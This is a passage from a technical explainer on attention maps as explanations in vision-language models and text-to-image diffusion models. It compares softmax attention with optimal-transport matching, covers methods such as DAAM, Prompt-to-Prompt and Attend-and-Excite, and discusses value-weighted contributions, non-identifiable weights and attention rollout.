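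A smaller ε makes the weights more concentrated. With ε = 0.1, the plan puts 0.99 of the weight for "dog" on B, while a softmax with the same ε puts more than 0.999 on A, so sharpening the softmax only puts more weight on the wrong match. With no entropy term, most entries in the plan are exactly zero. *Graph Optimal Transport for Cross-Domain Alignment* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2020) gives an upper limit of 2r − 1 nonzero entries, where r is the larger of the two counts. For 10 words and 576 patches, at most 1,151 of the 5,760 entries can be nonzero. Softmax weights and the weights of the entropic plan are never exactly zero.

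Song, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Prototyping for cancer survival prediction*, state the link between attention and transport as a lemma. In the lemma, the cost of each pair is the negative dot product of query and key, and ε is √d. The total for each of the M queries is fixed at 1/M, and the totals for the keys are free. The optimal plan is then exactly the matrix of cross-attention weights divided by M. They call this unbalanced optimal transport, in which some totals may deviate from their targets.

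The lemma is correct, but it doesn't show that attention performs a joint match. The total weight on each key is unconstrained, so each query is a separate problem, without the connection between words that transport would otherwise provide.

### Leaving words and patches unmatched

Fixing every total is called balanced transport, and it suits the example because two words and two patches pair off exactly. Most images don't pair off with their captions this way. If a caption has 10 words, the image has 576 patches, and all patches must receive the same total, each patch gets 10/576, or about 0.017. No word can put more than that on any one patch, so every word has to spread its weight over at least 58 patches. If the dog covers 20 patches, at most 35 percent of the weight for "dog" can land on it. Each sky patch also has to receive as much weight as each dog patch, even if no word refers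 to the sky.

Fixed totals also go wrong when words share a patch. In the image from the previous section where the dog's collar lies in patch 2, that patch belongs to both "dog" and "collar". A rule that each patch belongs to about one word would push the two words toward different patches.

Unbalanced transport replaces a fixed total with a penalty for missing it. If the penalty is zero, the result is the softmax, and as the penalty grows, the result approaches the balanced plan. In the dog and cat example, suppose the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one set of amounts is from another), with the same coefficient as the entropy. "Dog" then gets 0.57 on A and 0.43 on B, and "cat" gets 0.78 and 0.22. The highest weight for "dog" moves to B only when the penalty coefficient exceeds about 2.1. The match can therefore depend on a coefficient that someone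 has to choose, and the image does not directly determine its value.

Partial transport turns the totals into upper limits and fixes how much weight moves overall. *Learning to Rematch Mismatched Pairs for Robust Cross-Modal Retrieval* (Han, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses it to match whole images with whole captions. The data come from the internet, where some captions don't describe their images. A caption may fit none of the images in its training batch, and balanced transport would still assign it to some of them.

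The idea also applies to words and patches. Suppose the example also includes the word "the" and a patch of sky, and every pair containing either one scores 0. Each word can send at most 1 unit, and each patch can receive at most 1. If 2 units must move, the best plan without an entropy term sends "dog" to B and "cat" to A, and leaves "the" and the sky unmatched. If 3 units must move, "the" has to go to the sky. Partial transport therefore needs a good estimate of how much of the caption has a match in the image.

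Pan and colleagues avoid setting this amount by hand by adding an extra row and an extra column, which they call dustbins, to the table. The extra column represents the whole image, using the average of its region vectors, and the extra row represents the whole caption. Sinkhorn's algorithm runs on the enlarged table, so weight from words and regions with no good partner can go to a dustbin. They then discard the dustbin entries and sum the remaining pairs' similarities, weighted by the plan, to get a similarity between image and caption. Roughly speaking, a word keeps a match only if some region suits it better than the whole image does.

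### Matching relations

Even with dustbins, transport computes the cost of each word-region pair separately. The totals prevent too many words from matching one patch, but they don't account for how regions relate to one another. Chen, Gan and colleagues give the example of the sentence "there is a red book on the blue desk" and an image with several books and desks. If two books have the same features, they score the same with "book", and limits on the totals can't determine which one the sentence refers to.

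Gromov-Wasserstein matching compares relations instead. It computes a similarity between every two words and between every two regions, and looks for a plan under which similar pairs of words go to similar pairs of regions. The quantity to minimize is

Σ T_ij T_i'j' | c(x_i, x_i') − c(y_j, y_j') |

where x_i and x_i' are two words, y_j and y_j' are two regions, c is the similarity within one modality, and the sum runs over all choices of i, i', j and j'. Suppose "book" and "desk" have a similarity of 0.6, a book on the desk has a similarity of 0.6 with it, and a book on the floor has a similarity of 0.1. If "desk" goes to the desk, then sending "book" to the book on the desk costs nothing, and sending it to the book on the floor costs 0.5. The relation breaks the tie.

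Relations alone aren't enough, since "boy" and "girl" are about as similar to each other as "football" and "basketball", and a method that uses only similarities could match one pair with the other. Chen, Gan and colleagues therefore add the ordinary pair costs to the relation costs and solve for a single plan using both. They found that this worked better than solving for two separate plans, and it was faster because there was only one plan to compute.

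Chen, Gan and colleagues measure the relation between two items by the cosine similarity of their vectors, so their method doesn't represent "on" or "left of" unless the vectors happen to encode the relation. Joint matching is also a much larger problem than scoring each pair alone. With 10 words and 576 patches, there are 5,760 pairs and about 33 million pairs of pairs. They kept the problem small by using detected objects instead of patches, and solved it as a series of ordinary transport problems with updated costs.

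### SCAN and SPARC

Researchers have also modified softmax attention without using optimal transport. In *Stacked Cross Attention for Image-Text Matching*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2018) built SCAN, which scores how well a sentence fits an image. It detects objects and other regions, computes the cosine similarity of every region with every word, and sets negative values to zero. When words attend to regions, it divides each region's similarities by the square root of the sum of their squares over all the words, then applies a softmax over regions for each word.

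That division links the words weakly, because a region that resembles many words gets a lower score with each of them. It also works in the dog and cat example, even though the scores there aren't cosines. Patch A's scores of 2 and 2 become 0.71 and 0.71, and patch B's scores of 1 and 0 stay the same. An ordinary softmax over the patches then gives "dog" weights of 0.43 on A and 0.57 on B, and "cat" weights of 0.67 and 0.33. The division is enough to move "dog" to the right patch here, but it can also inflate a weak match. If "dog" scored only 0.01 with B, the division would still raise that score to 1, because no other word scores with B.

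SCAN also handles words without a match, in a later step that averages the region vectors for each word using the weights, then compares the average with the word. A word that matches nothing should get a low similarity there, even though its weights sum to 1. SCAN combines these similarities into a sentence score by averaging them or by using a function that favors the highest values. *TokenFlow* (2022) shows that when regions attend to words instead and the results are averaged, SCAN's score equals the sum of all pair similarities, each multiplied by its softmax weight and divided by the number of regions. This sum has the form of a transport cost in which only the regions' totals are fixed.

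On Flickr30K, a collection of photographs with five captions each, SCAN's best single version ranked a correct caption first for 67.9 percent of test images, compared with 55.6 percent for the best earlier method. Lee and colleagues describe SCAN as making image-text matching more interpretable, but caption ranking doesn't test whether the weights for a word fall on the part of the image it refers to.

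SPARC, the method in *Improving fine-grained understanding in image-text pre-training* (2024), addresses a different complaint, that the softmax is winner-takes-all. A word like "dog" often refers to many patches, but the exponentials give the highest-scoring patch much more weight than the others. SPARC trains an image encoder and a text encoder together, and for each text token it forms a weighted average of patch vectors. It computes the weights by dropping low similarities and dividing the rest by their sum. In the earlier four-patch example, where the scores were 3, 1, 1 and 0, dividing by the sum gives weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, compared with 0.76, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.04 from the softmax.

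The researchers tested each part by removing it. The table gives the percentage of images for which the model ranked a correct caption first on the MSCOCO collection, and its accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs without training on that task:

| Version | Caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 57.6 | 72.6 |
| Without dropping low similarities | 56.1 | 72.1 |
| With softmax weights | 55.2 | 70.6 |

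The softmax lowered both measures by about two percentage points, more than the other change did. But SPARC, like ordinary attention, computes the weights for each token separately, so in the dog and cat example it would still match both words to A. Improving the shape of each word's weights doesn't resolve the conflict when two words both match the same patch best.

### How much joint matching helps

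The cleanest test of fixing both sets of totals comes from a related problem, matching whole images with whole captions. In *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport*, Kordes and Dorent (2026) did this on Flickr30K, using separately trained encoders and 500 known pairs to relate them. They applied four matching rules to the same costs for 400 test pairs and measured how often the right partner was among the top 10.

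Picking the nearest neighbor for each query was correct 67 percent of the time from image to text and 64 percent from text to image. An ordinary softmax would have given the same results because it doesn't change the order of a query's candidates. The inverted softmax, which fixes only the total weight each candidate receives, and another one-step correction both reached 76 to 77 percent. Sinkhorn's algorithm, which fixes the totals for both queries and candidates, reached 80 percent in both directions.

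Kordes and Dorent also measured hubs, which are items that turn up as close matches for too many queries, as patch A does for "dog" and "cat". They counted how often each candidate appeared in a top 10 and calculated the skewness of those counts, where higher values mean that a few candidates dominate. From image to text, the skewness was 2.40 for nearest neighbors and 0.32 for the full transport plan. From text to image, it was higher for the inverted softmax (2.18) than for nearest neighbors (1.52). Fixing one set of totals therefore did not work as well as fixing both. But each image in this test had exactly one caption, so the constraints matched the data, whereas words and patches rarely match one to one.

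For words and regions, Pan and colleagues compared several rules inside the same model on Flickr30K. They used either detected objects or the cells of a regular grid, which are closer to patches. The score adds up six percentages, for finding the right item among the top 1, 5 or 10 in both directions, so the maximum is 600:

| Matching rule | Detected objects | Grid cells |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | 503.4 | 462.8 |
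| Cross-attention with partial matching | 506.8 | 469.7 |
| Balanced transport | 509.9 | 468.0 |
| Partial transport | 514.5 | 471.8 |

Partial transport was best in both cases, beating cross-attention by 11.1 and 9.0 points out of 600. Differences of a point or so probably mean little, since another comparison in the same paper gives 513.5 for the full model with detected objects. On grid cells, letting cross-attention ignore irrelevant pairs helped more than balanced transport did. This fits the calculation for 576 patches, where most of the harm comes from forcing matches that don't exist. Comparing all the test images and captions on grid cells took 15.0 seconds with transport and 42.6 with the cross-attention rule.

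Pan and colleagues also show where their method fails. Its maps for "back", "of" and "lifted" highlight meaningless or misleading areas. In a photograph of one girl carrying another, it confused the girl doing the lifting with the girl being lifted. They conclude that the method mostly models which things occur together, and they suggest that using relations might help.

The evidence that relations within each modality help is mixed. Chen, Gan and colleagues added their combined cost to the training objective of existing models and report gains on image-text retrieval, questions about images, captioning, translation and summarization. Kordes and Dorent found that adding a Gromov-Wasserstein term never improved their matches. They attribute this to their encoders, which were trained separately and didn't organize their spaces similarly enough. These relations can help only if they are similar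 across the two modalities, which is more likely when the encoders are trained together.

Yuan, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly supervised cross-domain alignment with optimal transport*, come closest to testing correspondence. They trained a model to match images with sentences, using the sum of two scores. One takes the highest cosine similarity for each word and adds these up. The other is a transport score with equal totals for all words and equal totals for all regions. The training data didn't show which region went with which word. They then used the model, without further training, to find the regions that phrases in Flickr30K captions referred to. A region counted as correct if its IoU with the annotated box was at least 0.5. The table gives the percentage of phrases with a correct region among the top 1, 5 or 10:

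| Source of the match | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 20.79 | 47.45 | 55.14 |
| Dot products from an earlier model | 35.09 | 64.35 | 68.48 |
| Transport plan | 35.98 | 70.33 | 78.97 |
| Cosine similarities from the encoders trained with transport | 41.12 | 70.42 | 77.48 |

SCAN retrieved sentences better than the simpler dot-product model but located phrases much less well, so good retrieval doesn't guarantee good matches for individual phrases. The transport plan was hardly better than the dot products with a single guess, but clearly better with five or ten.

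The best single guesses came from scoring each pair alone, with encoders trained on the transport score. Joint matching seems to have helped mainly by teaching the encoders better vectors, while reading the matches from the plan itself seems to have made the top guess worse. The equal totals may be the cause, since they force every region to receive weight even when no phrase refers to it. How much the training contributed is uncertain, because the dot-product model also differs from Yuan and colleagues' model in other ways. In a separate retrieval test, Yuan and colleagues changed only the transport term, and the sum of the six percentages rose from 459.2 to 466.3.

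### Whether attention needs the constraints

The "dog" and "cat" example covers one attention head in one layer and takes its vectors as given. In a real model, a query carries context from earlier layers. If an earlier layer has moved information about the cat into the vector for "dog", the query for "dog" can change, and its score with patch A can drop. The formula still scores one pair at a time, but each vector in the pair may reflect many others. A model can therefore learn to match different words to different patches without any rule that forces it to.

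This helps less in VLMs that block attention to later tokens. In "a dog and a cat", the vector for "dog" contains no information about "cat" at any layer. When the image comes before the text, the patch vectors contain no information about either word. Only the query for "cat" can contain information about the other word, and in the example "dog" is the word whose weights are wrong. The model can still work out which animal is which at a later token, but the map for "dog" will not show it. Sinkhorn's algorithm needs the rows for all the words at once, so it suits comparing an image with a finished caption and can't be applied directly while a model writes one word at a time.

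Multiple heads are another reason not to expect a correct match from each set of weights. In one head, "dog" and "cat" can both attend to the sharper animal, while in another, with different query and key matrices, they attend to different animals. The layer combines the outputs of all the heads, and later layers can use whichever differences are useful.

There is also some evidence that the constraints make little difference to certain predictions. Song and colleagues compared a Transformer with a transport version that fixes both sets of totals, using each to predict the survival of cancer patients from 16 types of tissue pattern and 50 groups of genes. Averaged over six cancers, both scored 0.665 on the concordance index, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. Song and colleagues take this as support for the link between the two methods. But their lemma covers only the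 version with free key totals, so the tie more directly suggests that fixing those totals didn't matter for this task. The results also varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.125 for a single cancer, so the comparison could easily have missed a small difference.

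## Attention maps in image generators

In a VLM, the softmax fixes each word's total weight and lets each patch's total vary. Text-to-image models also use cross-attention, but the patch is usually the query, so the reverse is true. A word's heatmap then shows how much of each patch's attention goes to that word, rather than how the word's attention is divided among patches. Image generators also allow a stronger test, because researchers can edit the weights and see how the picture changes.

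Most of these generators are diffusion models. To train one, researchers add random noise to captioned images and teach a network to predict the noise from the noisy image and the caption. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise. At each of a few dozen steps, it uses the prompt and the current image to predict the noise, then removes some of it. Stable Diffusion, an open model from 2022, does this on a compressed version of the image. Its network is a U-Net, which shrinks the image to a coarser grid and then enlarges it again. A text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token, and cross-attention layers on grids from 64 by 64 down to 8 by 8 pass information from those vectors to the image.

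### Normalizing over words

An attention layer updates the vectors that supply the queries. In an image generator, it has to update the image, so each patch supplies a query and the words supply the keys and values. Suppose the prompt mentions a dog and grass, and the word "dog" has the same scores as earlier with four patches, 3, 1, 1 and 0. Patch 1 shows the dog, patch 2 the grass, and patches 3 and 4 the sky, which the prompt doesn't mention. The prompt also has a start token, a marker that the text encoder puts before the first word.

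| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of "dog" | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| Score of "grass" | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | |
| Score of the start token | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | |
| Weight of "dog", softmax over patches | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Weight of "dog", softmax over the two words | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 2.23 |
| Weight of "dog", softmax over the words and start token | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
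| Weight of the start token | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.94 |

In a diffusion model, each patch's attention weights sum to 1 across the words, so a word's map is not a distribution over the image. Its sum can be anything from near zero up to the number of patches. In an example with only two words, "dog" has the same score with patches 2 and 3, but its weight is 0.12 on patch 2 and 0.73 on patch 3 because "grass" scores much higher with patch 2. Patch 3 is sky, so the weight of 0.73 shows only that "dog" fits it better than "grass" does.

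Because diffusion models normalize attention over words, their maps can show when a word gets almost no weight anywhere in the image. If every score for "dog" fell by 5, its weights would be near zero everywhere, while a softmax over patches would leave its map unchanged.

Each patch's weights must still sum to one, and in the example the start token gets most of the weight from the sky patches. Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023), in *Attend-and-Excite*, note that Stable Diffusion consistently gives this token a high weight. *Exploring Conditions for Diffusion models in Robotic Control* found that the start token's map consistently falls on the background, and attributes this to prompts mostly describing things in the foreground. People who draw maps often drop the start token and divide the other weights by their sum, which in the example would restore the 0.73 on the sky.

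Stable Diffusion's text encoder reads from left to right, so the start token contains nothing from the prompt, while the end token can contain information from all of it. Copies of the end token fill the unused places after the prompt. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) swapped the end tokens of two prompts during generation and found that the swapped token largely determined the overall shape of what the model drew. Some of the information about a dog's shape can therefore reach the image through the end token, which few heatmaps include.

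### Scoring the maps against masks

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, turned these weights into one map per word. Their method, DAAM, takes a word's weights from every head, layer and denoising step, enlarges each grid of weights to the size of the image, and adds them up. To get a mask, it keeps the pixels whose total is at least a set fraction of the word's highest total. A fraction of 0.4 worked best.

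"What the DAAM: Interpreting Stable Diffusion Using Cross Attention" compares DAAM masks with hand-drawn outlines on 100 images that Stable Diffusion 2.0 generated from ordinary captions. The outlines cover the objects in each image that match a countable noun in its caption. The DAAM masks had an average IoU of 60.7 percent with the outlines, compared with 21.1 percent for a mask covering the whole image and 71.6 percent for CLIPSeg, a model trained on labeled masks. On captions with randomly swapped nouns, DAAM scored nearly as well (58.3 percent). These are good scores for a network that never trained on masks.

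Tang and colleagues also asked people to rate the maps for other parts of speech, and discarded words that any rater found too abstract. For the remaining words, ratings were close to "good" for adjectives, verbs and nouns, and closer to "fair" for numerals and adverbs.

Both tests measure plausibility, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge for the ratings. The mask test also covered only objects that the model had drawn. DAAM sets the cutoff as a fraction of the word's own maximum, so it would produce a mask even for a missing object whose word had very little weight anywhere. Averaging everything may not be the best method, since *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) reports better maps from selected heads.

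### Editing the weights

Two months before DAAM, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, had gone beyond looking at maps. Working with Google's Imagen, they wanted to change one word of a prompt and keep the rest of the picture. Changing "lemon cake" to "pumpkin cake" normally gives a cake of a different shape in a different place, even from the same starting noise. Their method works as follows:

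1. Generate an image from the original prompt and save the attention weights at every step.
2. Generate again from the same noise with the edited prompt.
3. At each step, replace the new weights with the saved ones, but keep the values, which come from the edited prompt.

Reusing the attention weights saved from the original image produced a pumpkin cake with the original layout. The new image stayed closer to the old one when more steps used the saved weights. When every step used them, a request for a car in place of a bicycle still produced a bicycle. Reusing only the weights for "butterfly" kept the butterfly and let everything around it change. Multiplying one word's weights by a chosen factor strengthened or weakened its effect, for example by making a ball more or less fluffy.

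The two versions of the pumpkin cake started from the same noise and differed only in their attention weights, so the weights must have caused the difference in layout. A plausible heatmap alone doesn't provide this causal evidence. But Hertz and colleagues show example images and no success rate, and most of their edits replaced the weights of many words, heads and layers together, so the results don't establish what any single averaged heatmap means.

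Cross-attention alone may not determine the layout in other models either. *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing* (2024) reports that edits such as changing a car's color lose the structure of the original image when only the cross-attention maps are replaced. In a U-Net, patches also attend to one another in separate self-attention layers, which carry much of the spatial structure.

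Chefer and colleagues used the weights to fix a different problem, which they call catastrophic neglect. Asked for a cat and a frog, Stable Diffusion may draw only the cat. The softmax makes each patch's weights over the tokens sum to 1, but it doesn't ensure that every word gets a high weight from some patch. Their method, Attend-and-Excite, drops the start token, renormalizes the remaining weights, smooths each map, and finds the highest weight for each named object. The loss for each object is 1 minus that weight, so weights of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.2 for "frog" give losses of 0.3 and 0.8. During the first half of the 50 denoising steps, the method adjusts the noisy image, rather than the weights themselves, in the direction that reduces the larger loss.

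In a study with 65 respondents, people chose the images from Attend-and-Excite as the best match to prompts naming two animals 90.7 percent of the time. An earlier method, StructureDiffusion, was chosen 7.0 percent of the time, unmodified Stable Diffusion 2.3 percent, and the fourth method never. For prompts that paired objects with colors, Attend-and-Excite was chosen about 77 percent of the time. These results show that raising a word's highest attention weight tends to make the object appear. The evidence is less direct than in Prompt-to-Prompt because Attend-and-Excite changes the noisy image itself, so the weights may rise because the image now contains something more like the object.

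Chefer and colleagues also show that the unedited maps can mislead. When the frog was missing from the image, the map for "frog" still highlighted unrelated areas. A single patch can also get a high weight because it partly resembles the object, as when a silhouette looks like an animal's body part, so they smooth the maps before using them.

### Spill between words

Attention maps for different words often overlap where the objects themselves shouldn't. Tang and colleagues generated 1,000 images from prompts of the form "a giraffe and a zebra" and asked annotators which objects were present. Both objects appeared in 52 percent of the images when the two nouns belonged to the same category, compared with 61 percent when they were unrelated. The average intersection over union of the two words' maps was 46.7 percent for nouns in the same category and 22.9 percent for unrelated ones. Images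 with little overlap were correct 72 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 36 percent for those with a lot of overlap. This is a correlation, so the overlap could be a cause of the failures or just a sign of them.

Attention maps for adjectives spread even further. On average, an adjective's map covered 78 percent of the map of the noun it described, while the noun's map covered only 62 percent of the adjective's. In the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the map for "rusty" covered much of the picture. When Tang and colleagues kept all the attention maps fixed and changed "rusty" to "metallic" or "wooden", the shed turned gray or wooden along with the shovel.

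The map for "rusty" matches the word to the wrong object, because the prompt calls the shed clean. The map may still be faithful, because the word did affect the shed. The experiment can't show whether it is, because the text encoder had already mixed information between the words. "Shed" comes after "rusty" in the prompt, so its vector can contain information about rust, and changing the adjective changes that vector too. Chefer and colleagues point out that this mixing can also help a model. In "a yellow bowl and a blue cat", the vector for "cat" already contains information from "blue", so the cat can turn out blue even if its patches put no weight on "blue". The map for a color word therefore doesn't show every way the color reached the image, and it can't fully explain a mistake such as a yellow bench when the prompt gave that color to something else.

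### Joint attention in newer generators

Prompt-to-Prompt, DAAM and Attend-and-Excite all used U-Nets with separate cross-attention. Since then, leading open generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux.1 have replaced the U-Net with a transformer in which patches and words form one sequence. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (Shin, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes one version with 4,096 image positions and 333 text tokens. Each patch's weights sum to 1 over all 4,429 keys, so the weight a patch gives a word depends on the image patches as well as on the other words.

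Joint attention runs in both directions and gives two maps for each word, one with the patches as queries and one with the word as the query. Shin and colleagues found that in Flux.1 the maps with patches as queries localized objects better in most layers. They attribute this to the patches having to share a fixed total of attention when the word is the query. Papers label the directions inconsistently. Shin and colleagues use "T2I" for patch queries with word keys, while *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses it for the reverse.

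Shin and colleagues also found that the maps become noisier as the models grow. For editing, they keep only the five layers whose maps best match masks from a segmentation model and smooth the result. *Seg4Diff* (2025) found strong alignment between words and regions in one layer, the ninth, where individual heads covered different parts of the same object. Choosing layers by their agreement with masks gives more plausible maps, but it doesn't test whether those layers matter most to the output.

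Maps from the early steps still carry useful information in these models. According to *Diffusion Probe* (2026), the early maps in Flux are compact for objects the model goes on to draw, but scatter or shift from step to step when generation fails. In *Attention of a Kiss* (Cole and Grierson, 2025), a study of the video generator Wan2.1, the map for "cat" showed a cat at step 6 of 25, when the picture still looked like noise. With longer prompts, the maps of several words often overlapped.

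Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, asked whether the weights are even the best place to look. Their method adds extra tokens for concepts such as "cat" and "sky" to Flux. The concept tokens attend to the patches and to one another, but the patches and the prompt ignore them, so the picture doesn't change. For each patch and each concept, the method then takes the dot product of the two *output* vectors of the attention layer, which are the weighted sums of values. A softmax over the concepts gives the map. To test it on real photographs, they added noise to each photograph, ran it through the model and compared the maps with annotated masks:

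| Average IoU, percent | ImageNet, one object | PascalVOC, one class | PascalVOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM on a U-Net model (SDXL) | 64.56 | 55.95 | 10.97 |
| Raw attention weights in Flux | 59.90 | 54.77 | 27.04 |
| ConceptAttention in Flux | 71.04 | 76.45 | 51.39 |

The outputs beat the raw weights in every comparison, by the widest margin when an image contained several classes that the method had to tell apart. On ImageNet, a softmax over concepts raised the raw weights' score from 49.91 to 59.90. The value vectors alone scored below 30, so the outputs' advantage comes from combining weights and values.

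The gap to the raw weights may be smaller than the table suggests, because by Helbling and colleagues' formula, their raw maps use the word as the query, the direction Shin and colleagues found less accurate. Each method was also given the classes to look for, and the test, like DAAM's, measured agreement with annotated masks, not what the output depended on.

### Finding disease on chest X-rays

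A diffusion model can also locate things in images it didn't generate. In *Generate to Ground*, Nützel, Dombrowski and Kainz (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 162,651 chest X-rays with their reports. They replaced its text encoder with CXR-BERT, a language model trained on such reports together with images. To locate a finding, they added noise to the patient's X-ray, fed it to the model at each denoising step, and averaged the attention maps of the meaningful words in the report. They compared the result with boxes marking the disease. BioViL, the main alternative, compares image and text vectors directly, much as CLIP does.

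| Method | Average IoU | Contrast-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| BioViL | 0.27 | 1.03 |
| BioViL-L, an improved version | 0.28 | 1.14 |
| Diffusion model with CLIP's text encoder | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Diffusion model with CXR-BERT | 0.54 | 1.21 |

The diffusion model nearly doubled the IoU, although its fine-tuning had no objective for matching words with regions. CXR-BERT's earlier training had such an objective, and Nützel and colleagues think this is probably a key reason for the strong results. The contrast-to-noise ratio, which compares the map's values inside and outside the box without a cutoff, improved by only 6 percent over BioViL-L, so much of the IoU gain may come from how the map is turned into a mask. For pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), which varies a lot in size and position, the IoU was only 0.34, and BioViL-L had the better contrast-to-noise ratio.

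Attention maps can also score well without the patient's X-ray. When Nützel and colleagues generated images from the report alone, the maps still reached an IoU of 0.45, compared with 0.52 when the model received the X-ray at every step. Chests look broadly alike and reports often give the side and the part of the lung, so the text alone allows a good guess at the location. The X-ray improved the contrast-to-noise ratio more, from 0.77 to 1.23, which suggests that the maps do depend on the image.

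Even the start token's map located disease well. Nützel and colleagues attribute this to information the model drew from the image alone. That interpretation is uncertain because BERT-type models compute each token's representation from the whole text. The start token may therefore already encode the name of the disease, unlike the one in Stable Diffusion's usual encoder.

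## Attention weight and contribution to the output

How much a patch adds to an attention layer's output depends on both its attention weight and its value vector. In Helbling and colleagues' test on Flux, maps made from a layer's outputs matched objects better than maps made from its weights, which leave out the value vectors.

### Weight times value

Each patch adds its weight times its value vector to the head's output. The length of that contribution is the weight times the length of the value vector. In the four-patch example for the word "dog", suppose the value vectors have lengths 0.1, 2, 2 and 2:

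| Patch | Weight | Length of value vector | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.08 |

Patch 1 has three quarters of the weight but adds less than half as much to the output as patch 2 or 3. It adds about as much as patch 4, which has 4 percent of the weight. A heatmap of the weights would show patch 1 in red and the others in pale colors.

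*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) examined BERT, a language model that turns each token of a text into a vector, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The separator tokens that mark where a passage ends received very large weights, but their value vectors were short, so they added little to the output. Across all heads, the rank correlation between a token's weight and the length of its value vector was −0.69 for separators but only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Tokens with high weight and little content are known as attention sinks, and vision-language models have them among the image patches too.

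Value vectors usually vary less in length than in the example. In BERT, the standard deviation of their lengths within a head averaged 22 percent of the mean. The weights are therefore most misleading for particular kinds of token, such as common words, which had shorter value vectors than rare words but about the same weights.

Kobayashi and colleagues then tested word alignment, which attention weights had captured poorly in earlier translation research. For each output word in a German-to-English system, they picked the source word with the longest contribution vector instead of the one with the highest weight. In the best layer, this lowered the alignment error rate (lower is better) from 29.8 to 25.0. The word-alignment programs fast-align and Giza++ scored 28.4 and 21.0. Averaged over all layers, the error rate was still 60.4, so most layers aligned words poorly by either measure.

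A contribution's length also doesn't depend on its direction. If the value vectors of patches 2 and 3 pointed in opposite directions, their contributions would cancel. A long contribution can point in a direction that doesn't affect the next word.

### Different weights with the same output

If two patches of sky have identical value vectors, moving weight from one to the other changes the heatmap but not the head's output. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that even when the value vectors differ, the weights can change without changing the output whenever the head has at least two more keys than each value vector has entries.

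Take a head with 576 patches and value vectors of 128 entries, as in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Let δ_j be a change in the weight of patch j, and leave any weights on text tokens alone. The output stays the same if

Σ_j δ_j v_j = 0

This is one equation for each of the 128 entries. The new weights must also have the same sum as before:

Σ_j δ_j = 0

These are 129 linear equations in 576 unknowns, so they have at least 576 − 129 = 447 independent solutions. The new weights must also be nonnegative, but softmax weights are always above zero, so any solution works if it is scaled down enough. The possible change in the weights approaches zero as one patch's weight approaches one.

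Suppose four patches have the value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Keeping both output entries fixed and the weights summing to 1 imposes three constraints, so the four weights can still vary in 4 − 3 = 1 independent direction. For example, the weights 0.76, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.04 give the output (0.86, 0.20), and so do the weights 0.67, 0.01, 0.19 and 0.13. Patch 2's weight falls from 0.10 to 0.01 and patch 4's rises from 0.04 to 0.13, but nothing the model computes afterward changes.

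Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and called the rest effective attention. In BERT, whose value vectors have 64 entries, effective and raw attention are identical for texts of up to 64 tokens and differ more as texts get longer. With effective attention, the peak on separator tokens in the middle layers disappeared, which agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' findings from vector lengths. Effective attention weights can be negative and need not sum to 1, so they can't be read as shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version whose weights still sum to 1.

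The proof uses only the weighted sum, but a head also has to compute its weights from queries and keys. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) argue in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that a head may be unable to produce the alternative weights. The scores for a whole text form a table whose rank (the number of independent rows) can't exceed the number of entries in a key vector. The scores needed to produce a set of alternative weights are the logarithms of those weights, up to a constant for each row. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a small classifier on film reviews, with key vectors of 64 entries. They sampled reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and built 1,000 alternative tables of weights for each. Every table required scores with a rank above 64, so the head could not have produced any of them.

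If the keys are fixed, only a word's query can change. The query and the output each have 128 entries, so a different query will generally give a different output.

The objection makes it doubtful that the head could have produced the same output with other weights, but it doesn't prove that it couldn't, because Bhardwaj and colleagues sampled the alternatives at random. They still conclude that the weights can be non-unique. Even if the objection is right, the heatmap has the same problem. Two maps that differ only by one of the 447 changes have the same effect on every later layer, so the difference between them can't affect the answer, whether or not the head could have produced both. Alternative weights were also part of a 2019 dispute about whether attention explains a model's answers.

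### Rollout

Several methods try to turn attention into a better map. The simplest addresses the mixing of patches in earlier layers, which prevents one layer's weights from showing where the content came from.

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced attention rollout, which traces attention weights back through the layers. In its usual form, rollout averages the weights over the heads in each layer, then averages the result with the identity matrix, which represents the residual connection that carries each token's existing vector forward. It then multiplies the resulting matrices across all layers.

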